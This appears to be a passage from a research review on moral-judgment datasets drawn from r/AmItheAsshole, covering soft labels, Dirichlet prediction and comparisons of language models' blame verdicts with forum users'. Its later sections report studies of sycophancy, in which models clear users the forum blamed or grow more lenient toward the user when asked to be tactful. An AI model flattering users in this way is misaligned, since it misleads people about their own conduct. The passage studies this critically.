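An ordinary classifier turns its raw outputs into one probability per category. Theirs turns them into positive numbers that describe a Dirichlet distribution, which is a spread of possible vote shares. If a₁ is the number for "at fault" and a₂ the number for "not at fault", then

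expected share who blame = a₁ / (a₁ + a₂).

The ratio of the numbers gives the expected share, and their total shows how sure the model is of it. Here are three predictions with the same expected share:

| a₁ and a₂ | Expected share who blame | Chance that over 90% of people agree | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 50% | 81% | People mostly agree, but it can't tell on what |
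| 1 and 1 | 50% | 20% | Every split is equally likely |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | Almost zero | People are about evenly divided |

Training raises the probability that these numbers assign to the actual vote counts, calculated with the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood. If all eight commenters blame the narrator, a prediction of 1 and 1 gives that result a probability of 11%, while 50 and 50 gives it only 0.5%. If they split four to four, the probabilities are 11% and 26%. A high total therefore raises the likelihood when the model correctly identifies a story as divisive, but lowers it sharply when the model is wrong.

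This method improved the predictions, but no more than ordinary soft labels did. On the development set, the best language model had a cross-entropy of 1.043 (lower is better) when trained on majority labels and 1.027 with either alternative. Ordinary soft labels also gave a better F1 score, 0.346 against 0.296. Most of the benefit may therefore come from keeping all the votes. These scores depend only on the expected shares, so they don't test whether the totals correctly separate divisive stories from hard ones.

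### The best score a model could get

When people disagree, even a perfect model can't predict every vote. If 60% of a community blames the narrator, a model given that exact figure will still be wrong about 40% of individual members. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an imaginary "oracle" that is given the true shares for every story but not which people commented.

The observed votes are an unreliable estimate of those true shares, because three votes against a narrator don't mean that everyone would blame her. The team first fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the whole dataset to describe how opinion usually divides on the forum. They then combined it with each story's votes to get a range of plausible shares, and averaged the oracle's score over that range. In simulations modelled on Scruples, the estimate was within 1% of the oracle's real score.

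The oracle's estimated F1 on the development set is 0.682, so the best model's 0.346 is about half of the achievable score. People scored 0.468. The oracle's cross-entropy is 0.735. Always predicting the forum's overall shares would give roughly 1.13, judging from the percentages given earlier, so the best model, at 1.027, achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

The estimate assumes that commenters voted independently. The team counted only direct replies to each post, which helps, but people may still have read the top comments before voting. If they copied one another, the community would look more united than it was, and the estimated ceiling would be too high.

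### Soft labels or better labels

Collecting more answers per item can correct wrong labels, so a model trained on soft labels may improve for that reason alone. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of corrected labels from the effect of soft labels, using images of digits. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The others were blends of two digits, made by one model and labeled by another. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

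The new answers changed the top label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones. The team then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. One network, LeNet, gained accuracy on blended images as follows:

| Images | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators agreed | 14.8 points | 4.0 points |
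| Annotators disagreed | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |

The networks' probabilities benefited more. On blended images that people disagreed about, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between LeNet's predictions and the human shares (0 is a perfect match) was 1.61 with the original labels, 0.91 with majority labels and 0.48 with soft ones. Networks trained on soft labels also tended to be less confident about images that people were unsure about. This relationship almost disappeared with the model-made labels.

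This matters for moral datasets in which a language model estimates how much people would disagree, because the labels may look suitably uncertain but place the doubt on the wrong stories. However, the evidence comes from digits and very small networks. The writer of a blurred 7 could usually confirm what it is, whereas people who disagree about the sisters may all have read the story correctly.

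### When nobody could answer "no one"

Soft labels keep only the disagreement that the answer options allow. Suppose 100 judges all think that neither sister did wrong, but the dataset offers only "author at fault" and "other at fault". If they pick at random, the soft label will be about 50% for each, the same as if half the judges had condemned one sister and half the other. The Dirichlet method can't help, because a model could learn to confidently predict an even split over whom to blame. The oracle's score wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the oracle predicts the same forced answers.

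In the digit study, Pavlovic and colleagues asked about each digit separately, so an annotator could reject all ten. The team counted that answer as "not a digit", although the screen showed no such option. Asking about each person separately might likewise work better in a moral dataset. Annotators could say whether the narrator was at fault and then whether her sister was, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" each time. Two blame ratings from 0 to 100 would also work if the instructions define 0 as blameless.

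The builder would then have to keep each judge's two answers together. In the earlier vote on the sisters, 46 of 100 judges blamed the narrator and 34 blamed her sister. From those totals alone, the number who blamed neither could be anything from 20 to 54, and only the paired answers show that it was 30.

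## How models' verdicts compare with those of a human community

The studies below compare models' verdicts with those of users of r/AmItheAsshole. When a model and the forum's users judge the same posts with the same five verdicts, neither the posts nor the list of verdicts can by itself explain a difference in how often they blame people. These comparisons are observational. Because they don't change the labels or the training, they can show that a model and the forum's users differ, but not why.

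### One list of verdicts, seven habits

Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven language models 10,826 forum posts. They chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 to keep them out of the models' training data. They asked each model first whether the narrator was "the asshole" and then for one of the five verdicts. They took the forum's own verdict from the highest-scoring comment. The table shows percentages of posts, using each model's first run. The last column is the sum of "author at fault" and "everyone at fault", and the table omits "more information needed".

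| Judge | Other at fault | Author at fault | Everyone at fault | No one at fault | Narrator blamed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 76.4 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 41.8 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 79.3 | 5.1 | 15.1 | 84.4 |
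| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

All seven models are now outdated, and the last three were small even for their time. Their results still show that the list of available verdicts doesn't determine how often a model assigns blame. Every model could answer "no one at fault", but Gemma almost never did, while Mistral gave that answer for two posts in five. GPT-3.5 and Mistral blamed the narrator equally often, but GPT-3.5 usually blamed the narrator alone and Mistral usually blamed everyone.

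Under its official definition, "other at fault" means that the other party is to blame, and on that reading the forum blamed somebody in 95.5% of posts. Five of the models were within five percentage points of that figure, so most of the variation was in whom they blamed. The exceptions were Llama 2, at 85%, and Mistral, at 49%.

The full results in the paper's appendix show that GPT-4 chose "no one at fault" 6.5% of the time and "everyone at fault" 5.7% of the time, each about three times as often as the forum did. The paper's text gives these shares as 0.06% and 0.05%, which are evidently fractions printed as percentages, and wrongly concludes that GPT-4 used these rare verdicts much less than the forum did.

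These patterns held across repeated runs. Mistral's share of no-fault verdicts was 39.4%, 39.5% and 39.6% in three runs. Llama 2 blamed only the narrator in 79% to 80% of posts each time, even though its verdicts on individual posts often changed between runs.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen found a likely reason for Mistral's verdicts in its explanations. The forum uses "asshole" as a placeholder for whoever is at fault, but Mistral often considered whether anyone deserved to be called that. Few people do, so a model that takes the word literally will often prefer a verdict that doesn't single anyone out. The study didn't test this interpretation by replacing the word.

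Llama 2's harshness is harder to explain. It could come from moral judgments in its training data, from the preferences Meta used to train it, or from a habit of picking the first answer offered, since "author at fault" was listed first. The study didn't vary the order of the answers or compare the models' training data, so its results can't show the cause. They also don't support the claim that Llama 2 learned to blame from a dataset with too few categories.

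The seven models gave four different verdicts on the contraceptive story. Gemma chose "everyone at fault", but its printed explanation criticised only the sister who asked for help. A tally of verdicts would therefore count Gemma as blaming the narrator, even though it gave no reason for that blame.

Similar rates of blame don't imply similar judgments either. GPT-4 blamed the narrator in 18.4% of posts and the forum did so in 19.1%, but those rates could be the same even if they had blamed narrators in entirely different posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared verdicts post by post using Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. GPT-4 agreed most with the forum (0.34) and Mistral agreed least (−0.52).

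The alpha reported for Mistral can't be right for unordered categories. Given how often Mistral and the forum used each verdict, alpha couldn't be lower than about −0.38, even if they never agreed on a post. The calculation may have treated the verdicts as numbers on a scale, which would arbitrarily make "author at fault" closer to some verdicts than to others. The coefficients are therefore only a rough guide to which models resembled the forum.

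### From five verdicts to two or three

Other studies of the forum merge or drop some of the verdicts before they count blame. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) groups the verdicts by whether the narrator is at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) allows models only two answers. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* lets models reply freely and has another model sort the replies, with a "mixed" class for those that don't favor one side.

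| Judgment | Chen and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the narrator is at fault | At fault | "YTA" | In the wrong |
| Everyone is at fault | At fault | No matching answer | Mixed |
| No one is at fault | Not at fault | No matching answer | Mixed |
| Only the other party is at fault | Not at fault | "NTA" | Not in the wrong |

A reply that tells the narrator "You both behaved badly" therefore counts as blame in the first study and as mixed in the third. In the second study, the model has to choose the less inaccurate of two answers.

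Whether a model looks harsher or more lenient than the forum can depend on how blame is counted. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, Gemma blamed the author slightly less often than the forum did if only "author at fault" counts as blame (14.7% against 17.0%), but about twice as often if "everyone at fault" counts too (39.2% against 19.1%). The two rates are nearly equal (19.5% against 18.2%) if each is calculated only from posts to which that judge gave one of the two main verdicts. For Mistral, the same three methods give 6.2%, 41.7% and 44.9%, so it looks much more lenient than the forum under the first method and much harsher under the other two.

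Merging verdicts makes them easier to score. The people who sorted free replies for van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed more on whether the narrator was blamed than on which of the five verdicts applied. Chen and colleagues' grouping suits a researcher who wants to know only about the narrator, but it can't show whether a model that clears the narrator is blaming someone else.

### A test made only of people the forum blamed

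Cheng and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. In one test, they took 2,000 forum posts whose top comment found the narrator at fault. Between March and August 2025, they gave each post to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open models, with the instruction "Output only YTA or NTA". On average, the models answered that the narrator was not at fault 51% of the time.

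In one post, the narrator couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch. The top commenter said that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o cleared the narrator, praised the intention to tidy up, and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins. It blamed the park instead, as the official definition of "not the asshole" requires.

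*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version published in *Science* in March 2026, reports the same 51%. Both versions compare this with a human rate of 0%, which is zero because Cheng and colleagues kept only posts on which the top comment had blamed the narrator. If they had asked a second group of people, some would have cleared some of the narrators.

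*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* used the same collection of posts and asked 200 people for their own opinion of some of the narrators. They judged that the narrator was not in the wrong in 27% of cases where both the top comment and a model had found that she was. People might clear narrators more often across the full 2,000 posts, because the ones on which models disagreed with the forum were probably less clear-cut. Models cleared the narrator in 51% of posts, so they exceed human judges by less than 51 percentage points. They may still be too lenient, and the *Science* article reports that its result holds when paid online workers supply the human baseline.

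The two-answer format also makes the 51% hard to interpret. "NTA" is the most natural answer if no one is judged to be at fault, and either answer is defensible if everyone is. Some of the 51% may therefore reflect a milder disagreement with the forum than a claim that the narrator behaved well.

As a check, Cheng and colleagues let the models reply freely, and the rate rose to 56%. This does not necessarily conflict with the large fall in blame that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they removed the labels, because the two studies count replies differently. Cheng and colleagues leave out replies that neither explicitly affirm nor explicitly reject what the user did. If 28 of 100 replies affirm it, 22 reject it and 50 do neither, their rate is 28/50, or 56%, although only 28% of all the replies affirm it.

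A test made only of narrators whom the human reference blames can measure undue acquittal, where a model clears someone the reference blames. It can't measure undue blame because it includes nobody the reference clears. If a forum blames 200 of 1,000 narrators and clears the rest, such a test leaves out the 800 who were cleared. A program that always answered "author at fault" would get a perfect score on it.

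| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed narrators whom the model clears | 102 of 200 (51%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Cleared narrators whom the model blames | 40 of 800 (5%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Total disagreements with the forum | 142 | 500 |

The test would use only the first row, so it would rank model B far ahead. If a developer then trained a model to do well on the test, the easiest way to raise its score would be to make it blame the user on less evidence. Filling in the second row requires posts on which the forum cleared the narrator. An appendix to the 2025 version lists a balanced set of 4,000 posts with both verdicts, but the reported comparison uses only the 2,000 on which the forum blamed the narrator.

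Undue acquittal is still worth measuring because it can affect what people do. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was instructed to treat their actions as either justified or morally unacceptable. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the condemning one, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment had no neutral version, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from condemnation.

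The participants also rated the approving chatbot's replies as about 9% better. If developers collect preferences from people who ask about their own conflicts, those preferences may reward a model for clearing the user of blame, whatever categories the annotation form offers. A comparison of label schemas could miss this effect, because it would come from who supplies the labels.

### Favouring the user or judging differently

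When a model clears a narrator whom the forum blamed, its verdict may reflect flattery or a different judgment of her conduct. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* tries to distinguish these explanations using newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The models wrote free-form replies to the forum posts, and another model sorted each reply's verdict on the narrator as "in the wrong", "not in the wrong", "mixed" or "other". Of the 1,892 posts with a usable top comment, 949 (50%) got an "in the wrong" reply from GPT-5.6 Terra, 869 (46%) from Claude Sonnet 5, 975 (52%) from Gemini 3.7 Flash and 350 (18%) from Llama 4 Scout.

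The first three figures are close to the earlier result, in which models blamed the narrator in 49% of cases. All the other answers in that test cleared her, but here the other replies include mixed ones, some of which may say that both people were wrong, or that her feelings were reasonable and her action wasn't. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Terra excused half of the narrators.

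One of GPT-5.6 Terra's replies shows why a mixed class is useful. A customer had paid in cash, left the seven dollars in small notes as a tip, and thought the waiter had lost a larger tip by not bringing smaller change. The reply began with the forum's no-fault verdict but added that the customer's reaction was a little unfair to the waiter. With only two categories, this reply would have to count as either an acquittal or blame, although it contains a little of both.

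The study tests for flattery without using the forum's verdict. The researchers rewrote each post in the third person, with the narrator as "Person A", and compared each model's reply to this version with its reply to the original. A pair scored 1 if the model was softer on the narrator in the original, where the narrator was the user, 0 if it was softer in the third-person version, and ½ if there was no difference. A model that favours neither version averages 0.5.

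On 200 posts, the three newest models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. By this measure, the three newest didn't judge people more leniently for being the ones who asked. A model can thus disagree with the forum about many blamed narrators without favouring its user, so a low score on one test doesn't guarantee a low score on the other.

However, shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A model that was softer on the user in 60 posts and harsher in another 60 would also score 0.5, even though the point of view had changed 120 of its 200 judgments. The comparison also ignores differences in severity. In one case, the model found a narrator in the wrong for calling a friend's political opinion stupid when he told the story himself, but only "slightly" wrong when he appeared as Person A, and the pair counted as the same judgment. The rule does treat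 "everyone at fault" sensibly, because two replies that both find the narrator acted wrongly count as equal even if one also blames somebody else.

Politeness can also raise a comment's sycophancy score even when its verdict is no more lenient. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the forum's top comments to acknowledge the narrator's point of view but keep the verdict. A second model found the verdict unchanged in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored much higher on four common signs of sycophancy, such as emotional validation. Training a model to avoid those signs might therefore make it ruder without making it any readier to find fault.

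People rated the human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale when the comments were rewritten to be gentler. The difference was 1.66 points when the rater thought the narrator was in the wrong. Annotators of preference data may therefore be partly rewarding tact, and a tactful comment can still assign blame.

But asking for tact can also change the verdict. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to reply more receptively, its score on the flattery test rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote an ordinary reply first and then softened its language, the scores barely changed (0.48 and 0.50). An instruction about tone that never mentions fault can make a model more lenient towards its user, unless the model has already given its judgment.

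### The forum as a yardstick

The value of all these comparisons depends on how good a standard the forum is. Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that people who feel wronged are more likely to tell their story there than people who have done something obviously bad. This partly explains why the forum finds the other party at fault in 76.4% of posts. Simple agreement is also a poor score, because a program that always answered "other at fault" would match the forum's verdict that often.

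The commenters are also self-selected. Sachdeva and van Nuenen report that Reddit users are mostly young and are more often male, educated and liberal or libertarian than the general population. They assume that this forum is similar but note that demographics can vary a lot between forums. A model whose verdicts match the forum's may therefore have learned the standards of one fairly narrow group, while a model whose verdicts differ may be closer to another group's standards.

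The forum's members hear only the narrator's side. The sister who asked for the contraceptive might have mentioned that the shop was about to close, or that she had never asked for such a favour before. Rewriting the story in the third person, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* does, removes the narrator's voice but keeps her choice of facts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest retelling each dilemma from the other party's perspective, but someone would have to decide which details that person would add.

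Commenters also influence one another. Chen and colleagues tested this with 135 dilemmas from the forum, deliberately including a large share of controversial ones. Each of 2,159 people judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of forum users had agreed with them, but no arguments, and everyone judged the same dilemmas again.

People who saw only those percentages changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw no such information. Agreement raised confidence instead. Where confidence could still rise, it rose in 25.9% of judgments, compared with 8.6% in the control group, and it rose more often the fewer forum users had disagreed.

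Other people's verdicts could influence forum users more than they influence paid participants, because forum users can usually read those verdicts and the reasons for them before posting their own. The influence could also be weaker, since people who choose to comment may care more about the case. If early verdicts sway later ones, filters that keep only posts with near-unanimous votes, like the one for the long ETHICS scenarios, may partly select posts where an early majority discouraged dissent.

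The forum's official verdict on a post comes from one comment, which other users chose with their votes. They may have voted for a good joke or a clever insult as well as for the judgment. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 476,183 comments with a verdict, an average of 44 per post, but each forum verdict in their table comes from only one comment.

The share of all commenters who gave each verdict is a better standard than the top comment, and the models' verdicts followed it to some extent. When more of the seven models gave "author at fault" or "other at fault" for a post, a larger share of commenters, on average, had given the same verdict. Using these shares would also distinguish clearing a narrator whom 55% of commenters blamed from clearing one whom 95% blamed, which a test based on the top comment treats as the same error.
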